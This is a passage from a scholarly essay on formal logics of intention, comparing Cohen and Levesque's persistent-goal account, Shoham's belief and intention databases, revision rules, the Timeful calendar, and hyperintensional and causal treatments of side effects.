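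This agrees with Paglieri and Castelfranchi's view that every intention has a means and an end, but the counterexample gives that view little support. The outcomes in these examples differ because they refer to different times. The thickness of the trunk after the second stroke is a new outcome, and so is warning whoever is nearby now. But the time could just as well be part of the action. The logic already has tests for what time it is, so Anna could intend to ring when it is 6.02, which she hasn't done yet. She then needs no outcome, and neither does a dancer who wants to spin twice for the sake of spinning.

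So the mistake is in the encoding. Anna's commitment persists, but the formula describes what she is committed to as a kind of action, when she has a particular ring in mind. Prose alone would not have exposed this mistake, because the English version, in which she intends to ring *again*, doesn't contain it. The logicians introduced the fault and later found it, which is only a modest success for formalisation. However, the counterexample makes it obvious that anyone who builds an agent that repeats its actions will have to decide how it distinguishes one ring from the next.

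### A cup of coffee or a cup of tea

Another of Singh's counterexamples involves a man who runs a cafeteria. He has one order for coffee and another for tea. To serve either, he has to pick up a cup, pour the drink and take it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, since the choice may depend on which is ready or on who is blocking the way to the pots. In the end he serves the coffee.

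By Cohen and Levesque's definition, he hasn't done what he intended. They require that, just before he began, he believed he was about to carry out the whole sequence. He knew what he was doing at each step, but he had no such belief when he picked up the cup. The problem comes from placing the test [BEL (HAPPENS *a*)]? before the entire action.

Singh concludes that the man can't have both intentions. Creel points out that he can, since he may be committed to carrying out each sequence later, with the required belief. But then, after serving the coffee, the man believes that he still hasn't served it in the required way, and that he still could. Oddly, unless his commitment depends on some further reason, such as the customer's order, he has to keep the goal of serving another coffee, this time having decided on it before he picks up the cup.

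To fix this, Creel distinguishes two strengths of intention. A weak intention is a persistent goal of having done the action with some outcome, whatever the agent believed beforehand. A strong intention adds the agent's belief that he is about to do the action and that it will have that outcome. The man can weakly intend to serve both drinks, and he forms a strong intention once he decides to pour the coffee.

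The test that Creel removed from the weak intention, though, served to exclude intentions fulfilled by accident. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who intends to kill his uncle. As he drives to the uncle's house, the plan upsets him so much that he can't steer properly, and he hits and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Cohen and Levesque's definition correctly implies that he didn't do what he intended, but, as Creel acknowledges, the accident fulfils his weak intention.

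A better repair might be to keep the test and repeat it before each step. The man in the cafeteria would pass, because he believes that he is about to pick up a cup, and later that he is about to pour coffee. The nephew's accident would still not count, because he never believed that he was about to run over his uncle.

The problem is again in the encoding, since one can move or remove the test and still treat intentions as persisting goals. Bratman's prose account did better here, because it already described plans with gaps that people fill in later. But it did not show that allowing these gaps might conflict with another reasonable demand, that people know what they are doing when they carry out an intention. A definition that includes both demands has to specify what the agent must know and when, and Cohen and Levesque's requires the man to know too much too early.

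### Changing one's mind

Singh also objects to the idea itself, arguing that Cohen and Levesque confuse what an intention is with a policy for revising it. As a result, their account implies that the Anna who lost interest in the 6.10 on a whim never intended to catch it, although her whim shows only how easily she gives up intentions.

In Singh's own logic, an agent's intentions depend on her current strategy. Roughly, she intends whatever comes about in every future in which she carries the strategy out successfully. How long she keeps the strategy is a separate matter. One possible rule is that she doesn't revise it as long as it is going well, and Singh notes that many robots and planning programs work like this. But he doubts that any purely qualitative rule can settle how long an agent should persist, because the answer depends on the costs and benefits of acting and of further computation.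 In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, he therefore asks for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of agents with limited resources.

This time the idea is at fault, at least if it means that an intention is a goal that does in fact persist. The weaker idea that someone who intends something *tends* to persist with it is still tenable. In English, "Anna is committed to catching the train" could mean either. Bratman meant something like the weaker idea, since he traced the stability of intentions to people's habits. Cohen and Levesque's formula unambiguously states the stronger one.

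A careful reader of the prose could have found the problem by asking about people who change their minds. But the word "committed" hardly prompts that question, while the clause about dropping the goal prompts it immediately. I think this is the best evidence in Singh's critique that formalising clarifies, because here it exposed an ambiguity in the original notion, whereas in the doorbell example it exposed only a mistake in the formula. Creel's amendments don't help with this problem because they keep the persistent goal.

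Singh says in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification* that notions such as knowledge and intention need rigorous definitions if they are to be useful for specifying agents, and he did not himself conclude that logicians had started too early. He proposes separate definitions of intention, knowledge and know-how, which should make it easier to revise one without disturbing the others.

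### Becoming attached to a definition

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi warns that formalising can mislead the person doing it. "Deconfusion" means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about. Shimi, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science and works on conceptual questions about AI, had rushed to define goal-directedness mathematically, a mistake that another researcher, John Wentworth, pointed out. Shimi had also argued in a post that one could clarify goal-directedness without looking at applications, and later decided that this was wrong too.

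One trap is to become attached to a definition. The researcher, relieved to be doing mathematics again, starts studying the definition's properties and forgets to check whether it fits the original idea. Another is to judge the definition by mathematical standards such as sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi thinks an accurate definition is better than an elegant one, and that most successful examples of deconfusion need only basic mathematics.

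Creel partly avoided the first trap by adding and removing operators in his definitions and checking each version against a list of requirements, most of them inspired by Bratman. But he started from the persistent goal and kept it throughout. He counts it as an advantage that his amendments leave the theory's low-level definitions unchanged. The revision is tidy, but it leaves the problem about changing one's mind unsolved.

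A defender of early formalisation can answer that several of the remedies Shimi suggests need a formal definition. One is to imagine that the definition has failed and look for where. Shimi did this with a later definition of goal-directedness, looking for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. Another is to build several models that contradict one another, so that nobody can settle on the first. Shimi also tells philosophers and most social scientists to formalise more, since their training already makes them suspicious of formalising.

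Other remedies amount to spending longer on Carnap's informal first step. Researchers can put off the mathematics, list examples that do and don't fall under the concept, or begin with a single application. A commenter on the post adds that it usually takes at least three applications to get a concept right.

A defender of this view must concede that formalising clarifies a concept only if someone keeps checking the definitions against examples, and that the choice of examples matters. Creel checked his definitions against Chisholm's nephew and the man in the cafeteria, but not against someone who simply changes her mind.

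## The case for formalising only what a use requires

Creel wanted a single definition of intention that covered the cases of a murderous nephew, a man serving drinks and an alarm that someone rings twice. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, had a much narrower aim in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). He left open what intentions are and modelled a pair of databases that an engineer could build, one for what a planning program believes and one for what it intends to do.

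Cohen and Levesque inspired Shoham, but he was critical of their logic. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) reports that he and Kevin Leyton-Brown call it "the road to hell" in their textbook. The paper adds that the logic is so complicated that nobody investigated its basic mathematical properties, such as whether an algorithm can decide if a formula is valid.

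### A planner and two databases

In Shoham's proposal, a planner (a program that works out which actions will lead to a result) adds and removes entries in a belief database and an intention database. He treats the planner as a black box, so the theory covers only how the databases keep their contents consistent, not how the planner chooses.

An intention is an action paired with a time. Anna's intention database might contain the pair (board the train, 6.10 on Friday). Beliefs have times too, such as the belief that her sister will be at home at nine. Each action has preconditions, which should hold when the agent acts, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For boarding the 6.10, one precondition is that the train is running, and the postcondition is that Anna is aboard.

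Van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions*, list Shoham's three coherence conditions, which are rules about the combinations of beliefs and intentions an agent may hold:

- The agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another.
- Its intentions must be consistent with one another. It may intend only one action at a time, and if one intended action immediately follows another, the postconditions of the first must not conflict with the preconditions of the second.
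- Its intentions must be consistent with its beliefs. If it intends an action, it must not believe that the preconditions fail, and it must believe that the postconditions will hold after the action.

The last condition deliberately treats preconditions and postconditions differently. Anna doesn't have to believe that the train is running, as long as she doesn't believe that it isn't. An unconfirmed rumour of a cancellation therefore leaves her intention in place, as it did in Cohen and Levesque's logic but not in Rao and Georgeff's. But she has to count on being aboard afterwards, so that she can plan the rest of her evening. Shoham calls this an "optimistic stance" and thinks it suits planners, which keep adding actions until one conflicts with a belief.

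The coherence condition allows an agent to be optimistic about a plan however unlikely it thinks the plan is to work. An agent that gives its plan a one per cent chance of working is coherent, because it doesn't believe that the plan will fail. Van Zee and colleagues suggest that a later version could require the probability of success to exceed some threshold.

Shoham gives every intention a time because he doesn't see what an undated one commits anybody to. In *Why Knowledge Representation Matters*, Shoham (2016) contrasts "I intend to read this book", which he takes to be the basic kind of statement in Cohen and Levesque's logic, with an intention to read it from two to four on Saturday. The second commits him to reading at three o'clock that day. He also allows looser intentions that still have limits, such as reading for two or three hours sometime this weekend.

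This argument works well for calendars but is less convincing for people. Anna can sincerely intend to visit Rome someday without a year in mind, and her intention may lead her to read about flights or keep up her Italian. The logics that followed Shoham's paper are stricter than the paper itself, since each intention in them has one exact time.

### Two trips and money for one

Shoham stated his conditions in prose. In 2010 he published a logic for them with Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit. Write pre(*a*)ₜ for "the precondition of action *a* holds at time *t*", and let ◇ mean "in at least one possible future". For an agent that intends *a* at time 0 and *b* at time 1, their coherence condition is:

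◇(pre(*a*)₀ ∧ pre(*b*)₁)

In words, there must be a possible future in which both preconditions hold when the agent needs them. This sounds right, but van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, found a counterexample. An agent intends to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, and has money for only one of them. It considers three futures possible:

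| What the agent does | Can afford the workshop at time 0 | Can afford the conference at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, then nothing | Yes | No |
| Nothing, then conference | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing at either time | Yes | Yes |

The agent knows it can't carry out both intentions. But in the second future, it has the money for the workshop at time 0, stays at home, and so still has the money for the conference at time 1. Both preconditions hold, so the agent is coherent by the 2010 condition. The formula requires the agent to be able to carry out each intention when its time comes, but doesn't require it to have carried out the earlier one.

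Van Zee and Doder fix this by giving sequences of actions their own preconditions. The formula pre(*a*, *b*)₀ means that at time 0 the agent has what it needs to do *a* and then *b*. Two rules connect this to the preconditions of single actions. If pre(*a*, *b*)₀ is true, so is pre(*a*)₀, and if the agent then does *a*, pre(*b*)₁ is true as well. If the precondition for the workshop followed by the conference were true, the agent could afford the conference after attending the workshop. But it can't in the only future where it attends the workshop. So the precondition for the sequence is false, and the agent is correctly classed as incoherent.

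If two intended actions have a gap between them, the agent is coherent as long as some way of filling the gap would work. The 2020 version keeps this condition, which can become very long. With ten possible actions and three free moments, it includes a thousand sequences.

The repair may not have needed to be so elaborate. For the two trips, it would be enough to require a possible future in which the agent does everything it intends and each precondition holds on time. Van Zee and colleagues recount that they proposed a similar condition in 2015 but later judged it too weak, because it couldn't ensure that the agent fulfils all its intentions in the same future. That is a fair objection to the 2010 formula, but it is hard to see how it applies to a condition that already assumes the agent does everything it intends. Preconditions for sequences do have another advantage, since they let a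 modeller state a shared budget directly even though no single action exceeds it.

### A mistake in the formula or in the concept?

The mistake was mainly in the formula, since it was already clear that planning two trips with money for one is irrational. Bratman's demand for strong consistency had ruled out such a plan in 1987, and Shoham's prose had ruled it out too, because attending the workshop uses up the money that the conference requires.

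The prose was less clear about other cases. Shoham's rule about successive actions applies only when one immediately follows the other, so it doesn't cover two trips with a free month between them. It also doesn't obviously cover someone who plans three trips in a row but has money for only two, because she can afford each consecutive pair. His third condition, that the agent must not believe that the precondition of an intended action fails, might cover both cases. But whether she believes that she will have no money in the third month depends on whether "believe" includes beliefs that assume her plans will go ahead.

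The later logics deal with this by separating strong beliefs from weak ones. Strong beliefs are about what is possible or inevitable, whatever the agent decides to do. Weak beliefs are everything that follows from the strong beliefs plus the assumption that the agent does what it intends. Once Anna intends to catch the 6.10, she weakly believes that she will be on it. Only strong beliefs go into the belief database that the planner uses, so the planner can't conclude that Anna no longer needs a train because she will be on one anyway. This is another way to solve McDermott's puzzle about the agent who drops a plan because it is going to work.

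The distinction also helps with the dispute about whether Anna can intend to pass her exam without believing that she will. In these logics, if passing is one of her intended actions, she weakly believes that she will pass. That means only that she will pass if her plans succeed, which both sides could accept. A designer can therefore use the weak belief to plan Anna's July without settling the dispute.

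The 2010 logic had no such restriction on the beliefs in its database, and van Zee and Doder give an example of what could go wrong. An agent believes that it will attend a conference in The Hague because the trip is cheap. It also intends to attend one in New York, and believes that it can't do both. The agent is coherent by the 2010 condition because it can afford New York, even though its belief about The Hague contradicts what follows from its intention. They also found a circular definition in the logic, so one of its main theorems did not hold for all the beliefs it could express. These are ordinary mistakes in new mathematics, and Icard and Pacuit are among the co-authors of the 2020 paper that replaces their logic.

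Formalising therefore did clarify a distinction here, but it was one between kinds of belief. The formulas are also easier to interpret than the prose around them. Van Zee and colleagues write that a coherent agent "believes it is possible" to perform all its intended actions, and in the next sentence that it must not *disbelieve* this. An agent with no opinion about whether it can perform them all meets only the second condition, and the formula shows that this is the one they mean.

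Extending the logic to groups revealed a further distinction, between "weakly coherent" and "strongly coherent" intentions. *Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes Alice and Bob, who have to write a proof and an introduction before they can hold a final discussion and submit their article. Alice intends to write the proof, and Bob intends to write the introduction and then discuss the article. Their intentions are weakly coherent because there is a way for both to do what they intend. They are not strongly coherent, because Bob can't hold his discussion unless Alice writes the proof, and he can't make her write it. If Bob intends only to write the introduction, and they jointly intend to finish the article, their intentions are strongly coherent as well. Anyone designing a shared calendar would have to decide which kind of coherence it should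 check.

### Changing beliefs and changing intentions

Coherence conditions apply at a single moment, so a database also needs rules for responding to changes. For beliefs, Shoham could use AGM, a theory named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

Suppose Anna believes that the clinic is open on Friday and that the bus to it is running, and then learns that at least one of these is false. Neither logic alone nor the AGM rules determine which belief she should give up, but the AGM rules limit how she may respond. She must accept the news. If it had been consistent with her existing beliefs, she would just have added it to them. Her new beliefs must be consistent as long as the news itself is, and they must not depend on how the news is worded. Further rules constrain how she responds to news with two parts.

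In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that following these rules amounts to ranking possible worlds by how plausible they are. After hearing the news, Anna believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where the news is true. If she finds a bus strike more plausible than a closed clinic, she concludes that the bus isn't running. This kind of result is called a representation theorem, and it is useful because the ranking explains where the rules come from.

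Van Zee and colleagues wrote similar rules for adding a new intention:

- The resulting intentions must be coherent with the agent's beliefs.
- If the new intention is coherent by itself, the agent adopts it, even if every other intention has to go.
- If everything fits together, the agent keeps all its old intentions as well.
- The agent adds nothing except the new intention.
- It drops no more intentions than it has to.

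These rules have at least one consequence that isn't obvious. Someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and at the same time she decides to see a film instead of eating. If she deals with both changes together, she keeps the dentist and adds the film. If she deals with the news first, she has to drop either the dentist or the meal, and the rules allow her to drop the dentist. When she then adds the film, it replaces the meal, so she has dropped the dentist unnecessarily. A programmer could easily make this mistake by handling messages one at a time, which makes the example a fairly good case of a practical lesson from a formal model.

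The representation theorem is less impressive for intentions than for beliefs. In the 2020 version, a ranking of possible worlds represents how the agent revises its beliefs, but a "selection function" represents how it revises its intentions. The conditions on this function repeat the five rules almost word for word, so the function doesn't explain the rules. Motamed and colleagues improve on this for groups by ranking combinations of strategies, which is closer to how Katsuno and Mendelzon treated beliefs.

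The rules also leave out much of what Bratman thought was important. In his theory, existing intentions filter out conflicting options, but under these rules a new intention displaces whatever conflicts with it. Van Zee and colleagues explain that the decision to adopt the new intention is made elsewhere, before the database receives it. Keeping intentions stable is therefore left to the planner, whose workings the rules don't describe.

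This matters for the example that opens their paper. A household robot called Bobby is on its way to buy beer when someone tells it to go home and clean. It goes home, then someone else asks it to clear snow off a car, and the beer never arrives. A later version can schedule its tasks but can't reschedule them, and its owner gets no dinner. Under the five rules, a database would still drop the intention to buy beer if the planner passed on a conflicting order to clean. It couldn't reschedule the purchase either, because the rules let it add only the new intention. A clever planner could fix both problems, but the theory would then leave out most of what makes Bobby reliable.

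### Robbing a bank to buy a mop

In another example from the 2020 paper, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and wants to add an intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. It doesn't have enough money for both, but it could rob a bank at time 1 and afford both purchases with the proceeds. The two intentions are therefore coherent, and Bobby adopts the new one. If robbery is the only way to get the money, Bobby now weakly believes that it will rob a bank, although it has never intended to. Van Zee and colleagues credit their anonymous reviewers with pointing out this case.

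They propose that if Bobby wants to avoid robbing banks, its belief database should contain the strong belief that it inevitably won't rob one. Intending both purchases then becomes incoherent, so Bobby doesn't adopt the second intention. Alternatively, the designer can delete robbery from Bobby's available actions.

Both remedies would probably work in a household robot, but the first represents Bobby's unwillingness to rob a bank as a belief that no possible future contains a robbery. A strong belief is supposed to be about what is possible regardless of what Bobby decides. Here the designer has had to use one to represent a goal or a prohibition, because the database has no category for either, a pattern Castelfranchi would recognise.

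The lack of goals causes trouble elsewhere too. Van Zee and colleagues give a concrete method of revision in which the agent keeps earlier actions over later ones whenever it adopts a new intention. When Bobby learns that it can't buy both food and equipment, it keeps the food because it was going to buy that first. If it had planned to buy the equipment first, it would have kept that and gone without food. The database doesn't record which purchase matters more or what either is for.

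Van Zee and colleagues left goals out on purpose, and say that this helped them analyse revision. But they concede that goals are "clearly central to the revision problem", because an agent that knows why it intended something can look for a replacement instead of dropping it.

### From a journal article to a calendar

Shoham can explain what his work was for better than most logicians can. In his 2016 article, he claims "a direct link" between his 2009 paper and the success of Timeful, a calendar company that Google bought in 2015. If he is right, a modest formal model of intention, which left the philosophical questions open, led to a product people used.

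By his account, when he applied for money to continue the research, the funder asked him for possible applications. He realised that he dealt with intentions every day in his calendar, which was not very different from his late grandfather's. He then worked on a small research project with his doctoral student Jacob Bank and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, and in early 2013 they decided to start a company. The app came out in July 2014 and drew about 2,000 emails from users in its first month.

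The software stored everything that competes for a person's time as an "intention object", a record with a description, possible times, a duration and any conditions, such as a place or tools. Users saw four types: events, tasks, habits and projects. Shoham gives two examples of how the research literature affected the design.

One question was whether users should be able to tick off habits and projects, since to-do lists let people tick off tasks but calendars don't let them tick off meetings. The team went back to the idea that an intention involves commitment, and that someone who is committed to a thing keeps track of whether it gets done. A meeting usually needs no tracking because it takes place once people have scheduled it, so the team gave checkmarks to everything except events.

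The other example is about time. Shoham calls most to-do lists "lists of shame", full of things people write down and never do. He had argued that an intention needs a time, so Timeful required every task to have a date or a deadline. The app then put the task on the calendar alongside the user's meetings.

These are sensible decisions, but neither depends on a theorem, a coherence condition or a rule of revision. The idea behind the checkmarks appears in Bratman, and Shoham credits it to the philosophical literature and to the title of Cohen and Levesque's paper. The idea about time comes from his 2009 paper, where it is an argument about what commitment means. He arrived at it while deciding how a database should represent intentions, so formal work may well have prompted it. Still, Castelfranchi could cite both examples as successes for conceptual analysis.

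Timeful went beyond the formal rules by automatically moving a task to another time when a new meeting displaced it. According to van Zee and Doder, the 2010 logic already had a rule that revision adds nothing except the new intention, so in that theory the database would have had to drop the task and leave the planner to put it back.

The evidence for the link is also rather weak because it comes from Shoham, one of the founders, who was writing to persuade readers that knowledge representation (the part of AI that expresses facts in a form programs can reason with) still matters. Van Zee and Doder repeat his claim and conclude that his proposal has had some practical success, but they rely on his account and a news report of the sale. Shoham admits that the founders were motivated less by the specifics of the research than by how badly people needed help managing their time. He also names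 machine learning and behavioural science as pillars of the product, and nobody has separated their contribution from that of the intention objects.

He asks whether someone could have had the same insights without philosophy or logic, and answers, "Possibly, but the fact is no one did". That is a reason to take his story seriously, but many things that nobody has done are not especially difficult. A better test would be to give some users an app that requires dates and others one that doesn't, and see who finishes more tasks. This would test only the idea about time. To test the logic, someone would have to build a calendar that uses the revision rules and compare it with one that doesn't.

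Shoham and Cousins's slogan was "No notation without exploitation", but there is little sign that Timeful used the notation, as opposed to the concepts behind it.

### Is it still intention?

Van Zee and Doder admit in a footnote that their notion of intention is "rather restrictive" and lacks important characteristics. Pacuit's lecture course *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists a set of action-time pairs as only one kind of plan that an agent might commit to. Others are conditional, leave a choice open until later, or contain subplans and goals. A critic could go further and say that these logics are not about intention at all. A railway could store its maintenance schedule next to a list of facts about its tracks, and the two could satisfy all of Shoham's conditions, yet nobody would conclude that the schedule intends anything. Edmonds would probably say that the only trace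 of the original concept is the database's label.

Shoham can reply that what he formalises doesn't need to be intention in the full sense. A National Science Foundation grant abstract for a project to extend his database perspective calls intention "under-researched and ill-understood" and lists calendars and self-driving cars among its applications. He evidently didn't think engineers had to wait until somebody understood it. A calendar has to record what the user plans to do and when, and check whether the plans are compatible. If a list of actions and times is enough for this, the designer can leave the rest of the concept to philosophers.

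The reply is convincing for a calendar because the intentions belong to the user. Anna is committed to her Italian class, and she can delete it if she loses interest, so the database entry only has to be a useful record of her intention. The reply is less convincing for Bobby, because no user supplies the robot's commitments. When Bobby has to choose between beer and cleaning, or notice that a plan includes a bank robbery, some other part of the robot has to supply whatever the database leaves out.

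The position also assumes that designers can tell in advance which parts of a concept they need. Goals seemed safe to leave out until the reviewers thought of the bank example. Adding them later is not easy either. Van Zee and colleagues expect that goals would blur the line between planner and database, and their whole approach depends on that line. If the database has to find replacements for failed intentions, it is doing some of the planning.

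Researchers have put back some of what Shoham omitted. *Refinement of intentions* (2016) adds the relation between means and ends, and high-level plans that an agent gradually breaks down into actions it can carry out. Motamed and colleagues allow a group to intend an outcome, such as a finished article, as well as particular actions. Shoham's approach would add such things when a product requires them. Timeful's users could enter projects that take more than one step, such as writing a long report, so at least the high-level plans already had a use.

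## Whether possible-worlds logic distorts goals and intentions

Shoham could leave goals out of his databases, but most logicians of intention have to represent them. In his review of Wooldridge's textbook, Edmonds complains that it reduces an agent's goals to statements about "what would be true in a hypothetical, desirable state of affairs". He says this makes goals much easier to express, because feasibility can then be kept separate from planning, but he thinks it distorts the subject. The objection applies equally to the two main BDI logics, where a goal is whatever is true in every world the agent has chosen.

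Critics who want the concepts settled first can call this a confusion that the logic has preserved, but those who recommend formalising early can answer that formalising revealed it.

### How pain becomes a goal

Anna needs a filling. She can't have an anaesthetic, so she is certain that it will hurt. Her goal is to have the tooth filled, and she merely puts up with the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, however, four steps make the pain a goal as well:

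1. Anna has the goal of getting the tooth filled, so she gets it filled in all her goal worlds.
2. She is certain that a filling hurts, so she is in pain in every belief world where she gets one.
3. By realism, all her goal worlds are belief worlds.
4. She is therefore in pain in all her goal worlds, which by the rule for GOAL makes pain a goal.

Creel lists the general law, GOAL *p* ∧ BEL (*p* → *q*) → GOAL *q*. Giving up realism would remove the third step, but the logical consequences of a goal would still be goals, just as the logical consequences of a belief are beliefs. *Pro-attitudes*, a section of a survey of agent theories, treats this as a defect of possible-worlds goals in general.

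The result is harmless as long as it applies only to GOAL, because Anna did choose a future with pain in it, and GOAL means little more than that. It becomes serious if the logic also implies that she *intends* the pain, because the pain plays none of the roles that Bratman gave to intentions. For example, if the drilling turned out not to hurt, she wouldn't try again to bring about the pain.

### Two ways to block the step

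Cohen and Levesque claim to show how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee. They rely on the definition of a persistent goal, which an agent gives up only after coming to believe that it has been achieved or never will be.

Suppose a friend tells Anna about a new anaesthetic that she might be able to take. She is no longer certain that the filling will hurt, so the futures she chooses no longer all involve pain. But she doesn't believe that she is already in pain, or that the filling will never hurt her. The definition requires one of these beliefs before an agent drops a persistent goal, so her goal of pain was never persistent.

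This depends on what happens later, and it fails in two cases. The first, which Rao and Georgeff point out, is when Anna never doubts that the filling will hurt. She then keeps choosing painful futures until the drill hurts her, and believing that she is in pain is a permitted reason for giving up the goal of being in pain. The second is when the dentist convinces her that the new anaesthetic will certainly work. She then gives up the goal because she believes that the filling will never hurt her, which is the other permitted reason. In both cases the logic implies that she had been committed to the pain.

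Creel lists the inference from filling to pain as invalid even for an agent who never doubts the connection. Exceptions exist, such as a patient who is already in pain when she books the appointment, but they don't help with the ordinary case. Creel and his co-authors later concede that the original theory and their revision both keep "some vestige" of the problem.

Even where the definition gives the right answer, it seems to give it for the wrong reason. Pain is a side effect because Anna *would* avoid it if she could, even if she never gets the chance. But the formula depends only on what she goes on to believe and choose.

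Rao and Georgeff instead remove the third step of the derivation, since their logic allows goal worlds that match no belief world. Anna can have one goal world in which the filling hurts, as she believes it will, and another in which it doesn't. She gets the filling in both but is in pain in only one, so pain isn't a goal. The same method works for intentions, and it makes no difference how firmly or how long she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use this belief in planning, for example to decide to bring a strong painkiller.

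This is more reliable, but it lets too much be left out of Anna's intentions. She knows that she can't get a filling without going to the dentist. But we can give her another goal world, in which someone fills the tooth at her kitchen table, and a matching intention world. She then intends to get the filling without intending to go to the dentist. Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence was meant to rule out plans like this. The logic can leave the pain out of her intentions only because it can leave out anything she merely believes will accompany what she intends, including the necessary means.

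It is also unclear what a painless intention world represents, since Anna can hardly be committed to realising a world she is certain nobody can realise.

Meyer and colleagues report another repair, by Su and colleagues, who replace the single set of preferred worlds with a neighbourhood structure, in effect a list of the propositions that the agent prefers. "Anna gets a filling" can then be on the list without "Anna is in pain". But preferring two things together no longer implies preferring each of them, so Anna could prefer to get a filling and be home by five without preferring to get a filling. Pereira and Tettamanzi prove that a formalism based on possibility theory, a mathematical theory of uncertainty, also avoids the side-effect problem.

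### Two descriptions of the same worlds

Both main BDI logics distinguish sentences only by the set of possible worlds in which they are true. If two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, an agent who intends one also intends the other. Rao and Georgeff can't separate them by adding a goal world, because there is no world in which they differ. Su and colleagues' list doesn't help either, since each entry is a set of worlds. Creel includes this law for persistent goals in a table of what he calls their "appropriately weak logic".

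Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that the law is still too strong. A hyperintensional logic can distinguish contents that are true in exactly the same worlds, and they give three examples of why a logic of intention should:

- A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. In agreeing to the treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance.
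- A citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble. The monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go on ceremonies" are true in the same worlds. She intends only that her taxes are paid.
- A ticket clerk has a pile of 48 tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this is the 13.00 from platform 2 but is only looking for the number, and intends neither the time nor the platform.

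In each case the agent knows that the two descriptions go together, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Khaitovich and Özgün explain it by control in the cases of the patient and the citizen. The citizen, for example, controls whether she pays, but not what the monarch does with the money. In the clerk's case, the explanation is instead that the departure time has nothing to do with the clerk's task.

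They build on Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein's 2023 theory that an intention answers the question of what to do. Beddor and Goldstein represent that question by dividing the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. Someone choosing between bus, tram and walking has three cells, and can intend "bus or tram" because it combines two of them. In one version of the theory, people can intend only combinations of whole cells. This explains why Anna needn't intend pain. If she is deciding only whether to get a filling, and might be in pain for other reasons, then "Anna is in pain" doesn't match any combination of her cells.

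But "the customer gets a ticket for 13.00" does combine two of the clerk's cells, one for each platform, so the clerk would have to intend it. Beddor and Goldstein's other version compares what sentences are about. It distinguishes some sentences that are true in the same worlds, but not when both are basic (without words like "and" or "not").

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects with no cells inside them. Problems can merge into larger ones, and a function assigns to each sentence the problems that it would at least partly solve. With I for "the agent intends that", their definition is:

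I*p* is true in a world *w* if and only if *p* is true in every world where the agent's intentions in *w* are fulfilled, and *p* at least partly solves the problem the agent faces in *w*.

Together, the rules for compound sentences imply that a sentence bears on a problem exactly when every basic sentence in it does. In effect, the modeller lists the basic sentences that bear on each problem. The clerk's list contains sentences about train numbers but none about times or platforms.

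The logic keeps several principles. No agent intends both *p* and not-*p*. An agent intends *p* and *q* together exactly when she intends each. If *q* is true in every world where *p* is, an agent who intends *p* also intends *q*, provided that *q* bears on her problem. Without that proviso, the inference fails even when *p* and *q* are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms yield exactly the inferences that the semantics makes valid.

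But the logic has no operators for time or belief, so it can't express persistence or any connection between what an agent intends and what she believes. It also excludes intentions about intentions. And the modeller has to decide what goes on the list, which was much of what one wanted to find out.

Whether the logic implies that Anna intends the pain of her appointment depends on which problems are on her list. Suppose part of her problem is how to avoid pain, so she asks about an anaesthetic, learns that she can't have one, and goes ahead. Under the rule for negation, *p* and not-*p* bear on the same problems, so if avoiding pain is on her list, so is being in pain. She is also in pain in every world where she gets what she intends. The logic therefore implies that she intends the pain, though it wouldn't if she had never thought about pain.

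Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that Anna doesn't control whether the filling hurts, so pain was never on the list, or that her problem changed once the dentist said no. But they leave a formal account of control to future work, and until one exists, the modeller can choose the list that gives the desired answer.

### Would she have gone anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), defines intention using causal models rather than by what is true in the agent's chosen worlds. A causal model consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. One can fix a variable at some value, ignoring its usual causes, and calculate what follows.

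Roughly, an agent who performs an action intends to affect an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for her had the outcome been fixed anyway. (Sometimes one has to fix several outcomes together, and the definition then uses a smallest set that is enough.)

Suppose a filled tooth is worth 10 to Anna, pain costs her 3 and the trip costs her 1. Going to the dentist leads to drilling, which causes both the filling and the pain. Going is therefore worth 6 and staying at home 0. Now fix each outcome in turn:

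| What happens whatever Anna does | Value of staying at home | Does she intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tooth gets filled | 10 | Yes |
| The dentist drills the tooth | 7 | Yes |
| Anna is in pain | −3 | No |

Anna could stay at home if the filling were guaranteed, so the filling is part of why she goes, but she would still have reason to go if the pain were guaranteed. The drilling counts as intended because it leads to the filling, although it also causes the pain. The definition separates means from side effects, which Rao and Georgeff's logic doesn't do. It also captures that Anna would do without the pain if she could, and doesn't depend on whether anybody later offers her an anaesthetic.

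The causal definition can also separate some sentences that are true in the same worlds. If we fix in the model that the citizen's money is spent on ceremonies, this doesn't change whether she has paid, because the spending is an effect of the payment, not a cause of it. She still has to pay to stay out of trouble, so by this definition she doesn't intend the ceremonies.

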